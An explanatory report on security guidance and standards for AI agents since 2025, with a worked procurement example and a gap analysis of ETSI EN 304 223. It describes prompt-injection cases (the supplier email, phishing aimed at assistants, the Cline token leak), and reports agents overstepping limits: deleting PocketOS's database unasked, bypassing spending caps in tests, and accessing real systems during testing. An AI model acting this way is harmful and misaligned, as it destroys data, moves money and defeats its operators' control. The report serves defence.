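# Security guidance for AI agents and tool-using systems since 2025

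## What AI agents are and why their security needs separate guidance

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software, with limited human direction. Organisations use agents to write code, sort email, answer support tickets and handle purchases. Since 2025, national cyber agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have published security guidance for such systems, most of it voluntary and much of it still in draft. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

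Earlier security requirements for AI were mostly model-centred, meaning they protected the model, its data and its development, for instance by guarding training data against tampering. Because of how developers assemble agents, these systems also need action-centred requirements, which govern what a system may do, for whom and with whose approval.

### From a language model to an agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send a message. A chatbot is a simple program that passes the user's words to the model and displays the answer, and the user decides what to do with it.

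To build an agent, a developer first writes standing instructions, which are placed before all other input and set a goal and some rules. The joint guidance gives "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal. The developer can also set triggers, such as the arrival of an email, so that the system starts work without a typed request.

An agent also has tools, which are functions, services or programs it can call to read data or change something. The developer gives the model a written description of each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed format, ordinary software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, makes the call and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another output, which may contain another request, and the loop continues until the task is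 finished or a limit stops it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likewise describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions".

The division of labour between the model and the scaffolding is important for security because the scaffolding, rather than the model, accesses the payment system, using whatever account and permissions someone gave it.

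The loop also lets the model plan, because it can split a goal into steps and revise them after each result. ASD's ACSC and its partners count long-term planning and the pursuit of underspecified objectives among the traits that set agents apart from older language-model systems. As a result, the developer cannot list in advance which actions the agent will take, or in which order.

Agent memory is information that an agent stores and reads again in later steps or sessions. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffolding saves notes and gives them back to the model when they seem relevant. An attacker could plant false notes in this memory. Two open protocols handle many of the connections between agents and other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange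 tasks. Some agents can also create sub-agents to do part of a job.

### One purchase, from request to payment

A hypothetical manufacturer has a procurement agent that reads supplier email, looks up contracts and prepares payments. A warehouse manager asks it for sixty safety helmets before the end of the month. She names no supplier, price or budget, so the model plans the purchase itself. It decides to find a contract, check the budget, place the order, match the invoice and prepare the payment.

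The scaffolding searches the contract repository at the model's request and returns an agreement with a supplier at £14 a helmet. Agent memory holds a note from an earlier order that this supplier ships in cartons of twenty, so sixty helmets fill three cartons. The procurement agent sends a question over A2A to a finance department agent, which replies that the warehouse budget covers the £840. The procurement agent then emails the order.

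Four days later an invoice arrives and triggers the agent again. The scaffolding loads the saved notes on the order. The model picks out the amount and the bank account, compares them with the contract, and requests the payment tool, which creates a draft payment in the accounting system. A finance clerk looks at the draft and releases the money.

Nothing went wrong here, but the agent used a contract repository, a mailbox, another agent and an accounting system, and it needed permission for each. The manager's request, the contract and the budget reply came from inside the company, while the invoice came from outside. All of them reached the model as text.

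### Hostile text and the permission to act on it

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's rules and the material to be processed as one run of text, with no reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. If the helmet supplier's email contains a line telling the agent to save a new bank account for future invoices, the model may treat that line as part of its task.

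Criminals have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages built to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. Later the same month, another email-security firm, Sublime Security, described an invoice fraud campaign very similar to the helmet case, with injected text aimed at email agents. The invoices were for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The campaign shows that fraudsters now write for AI agents as well as for people, but not how often agents comply.

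In laboratory tests, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale gave ten frontier models access to users' money as agents, and nine bypassed the user's policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). That result is a reason to put a spending limit in the payment software itself, where no text that the model reads can alter it.

Such limits apply least privilege, the old security rule of giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The procurement agent needs to read contracts and create draft payments, but not to edit contracts or release money. If the company withholds those last two permissions, an injected order to pay the attacker fails even when the model follows it.

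A principal is a person, organisation or program that can hold an identity and permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners want developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys. If a procurement agent instead uses a warehouse manager's account, it gets all her access, and the logs record its actions under her name.

An access token is a digital credential that defines what its holder may do, where and until when. Software with a valid token gets access no matter who or what is running it, so a stolen token works as well for a thief as for its owner. Some tokens give much broader access than others. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that his employer, the cloud hosting company Railway, offers tokens for a customer's entire account, for one workspace or for a single project. Railway has a separate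 scheme for outside applications, which receive only the permissions a user explicitly grants.

### When the error is an act

A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives its user a wrong figure, which the user may notice before acting on it. A procurement agent that makes the same mistake creates a record in a real ledger under a valid identity, and somebody then has to discover and undo what the agent did.

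The joint guidance describes a procurement scenario in which an organisation grants an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all that access, which security engineers call a confused deputy attack. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

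That scenario is hypothetical, but in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. No attacker was involved. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, identified the agent as the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

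Railway hosted PocketOS's database, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's account of the incident. The agent found a Railway access token stored on the user's machine. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, so Railway's API accepted the agent's request to delete a production storage volume as it would have accepted one from a routine deployment script. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it was working on an unrelated problem and treated the deletion as a step towards a fix. Railway's web dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could reverse them, but the API carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API.

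Crane wrote that the agent had deleted every volume-level backup along with the database, but Abdelwahab said the backups had only appeared unavailable in the dashboard. Both men had a stake in who was blamed. Their accounts agree on the central fact that an agent with valid access wiped a live database.

Outsiders were involved in an incident at Cline, the maker of another coding tool. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort incoming problem reports. On 17 February 2026 somebody used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The maintainers' advisory in the vulnerability database OSV describes one change, an added step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token. By then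 users had downloaded the altered release roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

According to the security blog that LWN relayed, the attacker got the token through prompt injection when the sorting agent carried out an instruction that the attacker had put in the title of a problem report. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also classifies the case as prompt injection, but it describes the path from the injected text to the credentials only as reported. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the release matched the previous version, but anyone with the token could have released something far more harmful.

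### Which systems count

Only some programs that use a language model raise these problems. In its January 2026 request for information, NIST limited its questions to agent systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The procurement agent meets this condition even though a clerk releases the money, because a draft payment is already a lasting record in another system.

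NIST's scope excludes chatbots and retrieval systems (models that draw on stored documents for their answers) that are not set up to act autonomously, so it leaves out a search assistant that looks up documents and writes an answer. The exclusion seems right for an assistant confined to public web pages. It seems less appropriate for one that can read a private mailbox and also fetch pages from the internet, since a web request can carry information out of the company. A leak cannot be reversed, even though it alters no records. Someone who applied the exclusion literally might leave such an assistant out of a security review that it badly needs.

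A coding agent that edits files and runs commands, like the one in the PocketOS incident, is plainly inside the boundary. One that only suggests code for a programmer to copy is outside. A coding agent in a sandbox, a sealed test environment that its operator discards afterwards, is a borderline case. It is meant to change nothing outside the sandbox, but that depends on the seal. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The boundary therefore has to be based on a system's actual connections, even where they differ from its design documents.

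A fixed script that pays approved invoices every night causes persistent changes, but it isn't an agent because it contains no model and has no discretion. A programmer wrote each step, and a reviewer can read them all. Suppose the company adds a language model that marks each invoice "pay" or "hold" before the script runs. The script is unchanged, but an outsider's text can now influence which invoices get paid. NIST set no minimum amount of discretion, so the company has to judge for itself whether the system is an agent. The sensible test is probably how much harm the worst choice available to the model would do.

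### How separate the guidance should be

There is a decent argument that agents need no security guidance of their own. Much of what failed at PocketOS was ordinary: a long-lived token stored on disk, far more access than the work required, and a delete command that could not be undone. ASD's ACSC and its partners partly support this view, advising organisations to handle agents within established cyber security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a standalone discipline. Similarly, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is an addendum to general guidelines on AI security from 2024.

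The case for additional guidance is based on what the older frameworks assume. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and asked about the risks that arise when a model's outputs drive a software system's functions. Hostile data can reach the model, as reportedly happened at Cline. The model may be insecure because someone tampered with its training data. A sound model may also take an action that harms security without an attacker's involvement, as in the PocketOS case.

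A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion whatever the model produced. Security teams knew long before agents existed that a program should have only the access its task needs. This rule is harder to apply to agents because someone must know what the task involves before granting access, and an agent works out much of that along the way. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

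## Choosing which guidance and standards to follow

Standards for agents may be immature, but by December 2026 an organisation with an agent to secure could choose among advice from national cyber agencies, risk lists from industry groups, a European standard for AI systems in general, and many unfinished drafts. The law does not require organisations to follow the agencies' advice or the industry lists, so the choice depends on what the organisation does and who will later want proof.

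### Advice from national cyber agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance with its five partner agencies on 1 May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the first cyber security guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the five countries involved. The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

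The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Its design advice is for developers, its development advice is for developers and vendors, and its deployment and operation advice is for vendors and operators. A manufacturer that buys its procurement agent from a vendor is an operator, so it would follow the deployment and operation advice itself and turn the design and development advice into questions for the vendor.

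The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which could rule out many projects before the other recommendations apply. They set no threshold for either term. Looking up a helmet's contract price probably qualifies, but preparing a payment probably doesn't, since the agencies' own cautionary scenario involves a procurement agent with access to money. On a strict reading, the manufacturer should leave payments to a person.

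The agencies are not always that strict. Their conclusion recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding in steps, and elsewhere they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. A sensible reading is that low-risk work is the default and that anyone who goes beyond it should write down why. The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

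The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore consulted on its addendum from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and published the final text on 17 June 2026. The addendum is for system owners and includes examples at several levels of autonomy, such as automated client onboarding and fraud detection, which normally involve personal or financial data. The Singapore agency evidently expects organisations to use agents for sensitive work that the six agencies would discourage. The addendum also assumes familiarity with the Guidelines and Companion Guide of October 2024, so a company that adopts it has three documents to read.

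The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped write the joint guidance, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC told organisations to first work out how much autonomy a system needs, and it recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. It too seems to accept that such deployments will happen. The advice is a blog post that the NCSC plans to replace with formal guidance it is now writing, so a contract that cites the post should give its date.

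### What industry groups offer

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its ranked lists of software flaws. On 10 December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which describes ten risks and their mitigations for people who build or defend agents. The project also offers at least five other resources on agents, including a guide for developers and an application that users can practice attacking.

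Two other bodies publish guidance on many of the same topics. The Coalition for Secure AI, a group of technology companies that works under the standards consortium OASIS Open, published principles for secure-by-design agentic systems in July 2025. In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a membership organisation, published MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method for agents, and in May it published a guide to testing agents by attacking them. Both bodies write mainly for engineers and security teams. Like OWASP's list, their papers are consortium guidance and have no legal force of their own.

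The main argument for consortium guidance is that it arrived early. OWASP's list came out almost five months before the joint guidance. It also drew on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Governments now rely on OWASP's work. ASD's ACSC and its partners direct readers to OWASP for threat modelling and list the agentic Top 10 among their further resources.

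*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026) proposes making OWASP's principle of "least agency" a formal requirement in federal procurement. Under this principle, an agent gets only the autonomy that its authorised task requires. The paper is a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

One objection to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's list is that many contributors sell remedies for the risks it names. In endorsements published with the list, the security company HUMAN promoted its own product for governing agents, and Lasso Security advertised its "runtime-intent security solutions". One of the list's co-leads works at Tenable, another security vendor. This doesn't prove that any risk was included because someone sells a remedy for it, but it is a reason to check whether a mitigation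 requires a new product or whether narrower permissions might be enough.

A list of ten risks also sets no minimum for compliance, so a vendor can say that it follows OWASP after doing a great deal of work or hardly any, and customers have no agreed way to tell which. OWASP has since introduced a maturity framework that helps organisations compare their governance with their adoption of agents (Poireault, 2026, *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*). The framework is useful to the organisation itself, but a customer wants to know how secure a particular agent is.

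Overlap is a smaller problem, but it wastes time, because a team that reads all three groups' papers will read about prompt injection and excessive permissions repeatedly, under slightly different names. Most teams would do better to pick one list and use it for every agent they run.

### NIST's path since August 2025

NIST has promised a control overlay for AI agents, which would be more exacting than a list of risks. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must draw on when they secure their systems. An overlay selects controls from this catalogue and adapts them for one kind of system. In principle, an agent overlay would give agencies a definite set of controls to apply, which assessors could then check.

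On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper proposing overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. On 8 January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion. The same day, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its request for information on agent security in the Federal Register, with comments due by 9 March.

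The center launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before that deadline. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. On the initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST describes its role in the standards work as producing "voluntary guidelines" to inform the standards that industry writes.

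In May NIST published a summary of the responses as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents present new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. They also broadly agreed that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

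The agent overlays have made little visible progress in the meantime. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, recorded a name change on 20 October 2026. In early December, more than fifteen months after the concept paper, it still had no draft of the single-agent or multi-agent overlay. Its only overlay text was the January outline for predictive AI. In March, Siskind and colleagues had urged NIST to prioritize the two agent overlays and to issue interim instructions for agencies that could not wait, because federal deployments were already under way.

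The project's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term is "Super Intelligence", or "SI", so NIST's planned overlays now refer to "SI Agents", which are the same agents as before. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which the overlays do not address.

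*AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that NIST has not changed its earlier publications and that some agencies still write "AI". A search for US guidance therefore needs both terms.

### Where the formal standards bodies stand

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has approved through its own procedure. On 14 January 2026, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) announced one such standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is written for vendors, integrators and operators, and covers AI in general. ETSI also announced a follow-up report on generative AI, with topics such as deepfakes and copyright.

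The recent publications on ETSI's *TC SAI* committee page cover computing platforms, incident reporting and harm from generative AI, and none is specifically about agents. But the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, presents the existing standard as the baseline for agents, judging by the title of his October talk in the conference programme, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026).

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is working on many documents about agents but has not approved any. *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), from the ITU's security group, ITU-T Study Group 17, counted 25 work items on agents in June 2026, 17 of them new that month. The group had "determined" one text, on AI security in general, meaning it judged the text ready for the final approval stage. One of the new items is a report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, the agent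 that an intruder had inserted into Cline's software four months earlier.

Most of this work is some way from completion. The ITU registered *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* in April 2025 and expects to finish it in March 2027. Its *Technical Report* on methods for evaluating agent security is due in December 2027, and its *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* is planned for the last quarter of 2028.

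In June, ITU-T Study Group 17 asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains core internet protocols, to share its plans for agents by the end of August and to map its work against the ITU's list. The request suggests that the two bodies had no shared understanding of who was doing what.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. Several responses to NIST cited it. An organisation can be certified against it, but the certificate covers a management system and does not show that a given agent is secure. ITU lists two ISO/IEC committees as contacts for its framework on autonomous agents. It also lists the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act.

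### How far the standards lag behind the agents

The length of the delay depends on when agents came into wide use, which has no agreed date. Steve Wilson, a co-chair of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, said that agents moved from experiments to real deployments during 2025. Tal Skverer of the security company Astrix, who endorsed the same list, thought that production systems were still in their early stages that December. The table counts from January 2025, which gives the longest delay that Wilson's account supports. Counting from the middle of the year would shorten the delay by about six months.

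| Document | Status | Date | Months after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Consortium guidance, voluntary | December 2025 | 11 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (AI in general) | Formal standard, voluntary | January 2026 | 12 |
| Joint guidance of the six agencies | Government advice, voluntary | May 2026 | 16 |
| Singapore addendum | Government advice, voluntary, final | June 2026 | 17 |
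| NCSC interim advice | Government advice, voluntary, to be replaced | August 2026 | 19 |
| NIST agent overlays | No public draft in early December 2026 | None announced | At least 23 |
| ITU security requirements for agents | Draft | Target: March 2027 | 26 |
| ITU framework for autonomous agents | Draft | Target: late 2028 | 45 to 47 |

If the ITU keeps to its schedule, it will publish its first requirements written for agents fifteen months after OWASP's list and about two years after the earliest consortium guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance's February 2025 paper.

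Formal procedure explains only part of this. In Slovenia, EN 304 223 took about four months to go from a September 2025 draft to publication on 6 January 2026, including a public enquiry that closed on 30 November, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). ETSI had the advantage of an earlier technical specification with the same principles. By contrast, the ITU scheduled its group on trust and identity for agents, whose tasks include defining terms, to launch only in July 2026. ETSI and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea are also exploring an industry-led approach to AI standards, modelled on the partnership behind mobile network specifications, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*.

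Commercial and national interests can also influence formal standards bodies. The listed supporters of the ITU's draft requirements are China Mobile, the equipment maker ZTE, the phone maker vivo and China's industry ministry. NIST gave "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim of its initiative. Readers who are wary of OWASP because of its vendors have the same reason to check who drafts the formal texts.

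### Extending old frameworks or starting again

The most common position among those who answered NIST's request is that it should add agent-specific overlays or profiles to its current publications. Wallsten and Lam (2026) report this in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of more than 80 substantive comments written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Supporters include Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade groups ITI and USTelecom, and the research centre CSET. Companies that have built compliance programmes around NIST's publications have an interest in keeping them. The six cyber agencies do not have that interest, but they also advise organisations to work within established frameworks.

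Siskind and colleagues also favour extending existing guidance, but the gaps they list are substantial. SP 800-53 assumes that an organisation can log actions and attribute them to specific actors, which becomes very difficult when agents create other agents. NIST's secure-development profile for generative AI covers the model but not the deployment or operation of agents. NIST's systems-engineering publication assumes that software does exactly what it was programmed to do.

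The ITU is putting more of its effort into new texts. The proposal for its draft requirements is based on the view that existing AI security standards do not yet give comprehensive guidance for agents. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security group, told the ITU that the work was comparable in scope to the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, a layered scheme for computer networks that standards bodies drew up about four decades ago. OSI is a mixed precedent, because engineers still use its layers to describe networks but the internet runs on TCP/IP, a rival set of protocols developed through a quicker and less formal process.

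The disagreement matters less for an agent that stays inside one organisation. The procurement agent's tokens, logs and approval rules all have counterparts in existing catalogues, so extending those catalogues seems better there. Many of the ITU's new items concern identity and trust between agents that belong to different organisations, which the older frameworks cover less well. If the manufacturer later lets its agent negotiate with suppliers' agents, the case for new standards gets stronger.

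New standards could also distort competition. Several companies are each urging NIST to adopt their own approach to agent identity, and Wallsten and Lam warn that every other firm would have to build to whichever design NIST chose. They are less worried that one company could capture the process, because the commenters sell products at many layers of an agent system. ACT, an association of app developers, is concerned that guidance written for companies with the resources of the largest cloud providers could shut out small developers.

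### When voluntary guidance binds

The joint guidance is not legally binding, but Mayer Brown says it may influence regulators and industry standards, and advises companies to consider it when they manage risk through contracts. A contract is the most direct way to make guidance binding, because if the manufacturer's agreement with its agent vendor names a document, failure to follow it can be a breach.

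It is safer for a contract clause to name particular controls, such as short-lived credentials or a person's approval for every payment, than to have the vendor promise to "follow the joint guidance." That guidance contains more than 100 recommendations of varying precision, and the two sides could argue for years about what counts as a low-risk task.

Other pressures come from outside the contract. Wallsten and Lam argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases, and federal buyers and insurers to copy it into their own requirements. This is a forecast, and they cite no ruling about an agent, but it is plausible because a judge or underwriter deciding whether a company took reasonable care will look for written guidance. If they are right, a company that departs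 from well-known advice should at least record its reasons.

In the EU, a standard can gain legal weight when the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it in support of a law, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppliers may prove compliance in other ways, but this usually takes more effort.

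Standards are being prepared for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of them. ETSI announced EN 304 223 without linking it to any particular law. The "EN" marks it as a European standard, which does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

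### A small company, a federal agency and an EU supplier

A small company such as the helmet manufacturer should start with the joint guidance. Its appendix lists ordinary security measures to put in place before deploying any agent, including least privilege and credentials that expire when a job is done. The company can then use OWASP's list as its only catalogue of threats, and map its workflows with the Singapore addendum's method to find where an attacker could get in. It can ignore the ITU's drafts for now.

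If the manufacturer wants the agent to keep preparing payments, it should record that this probably goes beyond the low-risk uses the six agencies advise, and explain why a clerk's approval makes the remaining risk acceptable. If a large customer or an insurer requires a different document, the manufacturer should address that one first, because someone will check it.

A federal agency has less freedom because it has to begin with SP 800-53 and adapt the controls itself until NIST publishes the agent overlays. The joint guidance is the natural source for those adaptations, since CISA and the US National Security Agency helped write it. The agency can also write OWASP's least-agency principle into its purchasing documents without waiting for a government-wide rule. It should record these decisions control by control so staff can compare them with NIST's draft when it appears.

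For a supplier that sells agent software in the EU, EN 304 223 is a sensible base because it is a finished European standard that customers can cite in a contract. The supplier should add OWASP's list or the joint guidance to cover what the agent does once it has access to a customer's systems. It also needs to check whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies to its product and, if so, track the 17 standards as they go through approval, since those are most likely to affect whether it can sell. Waiting for the ITU makes little sense because software that goes on sale in early 2027 will have been in use for well over a year before the framework for autonomous agents is due.

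## Checking what a model-centred standard leaves uncovered

A supplier that builds on EN 304 223 needs to know which of an agent's risks the standard does not cover. The supplier can find out through a gap analysis, by sorting the provisions by what they protect, applying them to a deployment, and looking for a loss that none of them would prevent.

### Thirteen principles and the UK code behind them

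The full text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 13 principles in five phases:

- **Design:** raise awareness of AI security threats, design the system for security as well as performance, evaluate threats and manage risks, and enable human responsibility.
- **Development:** identify, track and protect assets, secure the infrastructure, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test the system.
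- **Deployment:** communicate with end-users and others whom the system affects.
- **Maintenance:** provide security updates and monitor the system's behaviour.
- **End of life:** dispose of data and models properly.

The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Most provisions apply to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, or to system operators, who deploy it. For the procurement agent, the vendor is the developer and the manufacturer is the operator.

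The standard's wording is older than its date suggests, because nearly all of it comes from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January 2025 after a consultation the previous summer. The government planned from the start to submit the code to ETSI. It also commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The provisions were therefore largely settled before the first consortium guidance on agents appeared in February 2025.

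The standard's definitions reflect its focus on models. ETSI defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions". The definitions mention actions only in a note on the word "prediction", as something that can follow a prediction. The standard does not define "agent" or "tool".

### What the 72 provisions protect

Twenty-eight of the provisions protect the model, its data and its prompts. For example, developers must document where public training data came from and release cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) so that others can check that a model component is genuine. ETSI also recommends that threat modelling cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, as well as model inversion and membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model to learn something about that data. None of these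 three attacks involves a system doing something it shouldn't in someone else's software.

Another 38 provisions apply ordinary security management to AI, including staff training, an inventory of assets, due diligence on suppliers, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, an incident plan and security patches. An agent needs these as much as any other system does.

That leaves six provisions that bear on what the system does. Three are requirements:

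- Developers and operators must ensure that the system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed".
- Where they rely on human oversight to control a risk, they must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.
- Operators must log system and user actions.

The other three are recommendations: to build in the means for human oversight, to make outputs easy for people to assess, and to analyse the logs for anomalies. An operator could therefore meet every requirement without anyone reading the logs.

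Sorting the provisions takes some judgement. Developers must also manage the risk from model functions that the system doesn't use, and this requirement could count as a limit on action. But only the permission provision clearly restricts in advance what a system can do to other systems. The remaining five help people notice or stop an action.

### A compliant deployment that pays a false invoice

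Suppose the manufacturer and its vendor follow all 72 provisions, including the recommendations. Independent testers tried prompt injection, and the agent resisted it. The agent can draft payments but not release them, and someone analyses the logs every week.

A criminal takes over the helmet supplier's mailbox and replies to a genuine order, claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The attached invoice is for the correct £840 but gives the criminal's account number. The email relies on a false statement of a kind that has fooled human clerks for years, and it contains no hidden text or instructions to the agent.

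The company's filters check the email, in line with ETSI's provision on sanitising inputs, and find nothing malicious. The standard does not require a limit on what outside text can cause the agent to do. The agent has to read the amount due from the invoice, but the invoice's text should not determine which account the agent pays.

The agent then saves the new account number in its memory, so the lie will also affect later invoices. ETSI requires the company to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, but the agent is authorised to write to its own memory. No provision covers which facts it may store based only on an outsider's claim.

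Next, the model compares the invoice with the contract and finds two different account numbers. It treats the newer number as a replacement for the older one, which is a reasonable guess but wrong. The company needed a rule requiring the agent to stop and refer such conflicts to a person.

When the agent calls the payment tool, it uses a permission that its job requires and that the company has risk assessed. That permission covers draft payments in general. The standard does not require software outside the model to check this particular draft. Such a check could have rejected a payment to any account missing from the company's supplier register.

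The finance clerk sees the supplier's name, the amount and a note from the agent that the invoice matches the order and the contract price. All of this is true and, as ETSI recommends, easy to assess. But the note leaves out the change of account, and she releases the money. Nothing obliges the company to show her the important facts from another source, although ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources.

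The logs record the right agent paying a known supplier the expected amount, so the weekly analysis finds nothing odd. Three weeks later the real supplier asks for its money. The company can restore the agent to a known good state, which ETSI also recommends, but that does not recover the £840. Holding the first payment to any new account for a few days would have helped, but no provision requires a delay or a way to reverse an action.

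ETSI requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but this provision does not help an engineer decide how the payment step should work. If it is read strictly, as guaranteeing an outcome, the deployment breached it because the system did not withstand the email. On that reading, every successful fraud is a breach, and the company finds out only after the money has gone.

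### The same provisions, read as broadly as possible

The permission provision can protect a deployment much more than it did here. What counts as "required for functionality" depends on how the company describes the function. If the function is to prepare payments, the agent needs access to the payment tool, and the provision doesn't limit which accounts it can pay. If the function is to prepare payments to contracted suppliers at their registered accounts, the ability to pay any other account is excess permission. The company then has to remove it, and the payment tool will reject the false invoice.

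ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the published successor to the UK's implementation guide, gives good support for the broad reading. It explicitly links the permission provision to "agentic systems", whose actions are not fully predictable and which an attacker can coerce. ETSI says the risk assessment should cover all possible states of the model, including those that nobody designed or expected. For a chatbot connected to other services, it suggests examining what would happen if the chatbot used those connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. It also suggests listing the connections with their permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do. A specialist would probably object at once to the procurement agent's permission to "create draft payments to any account".

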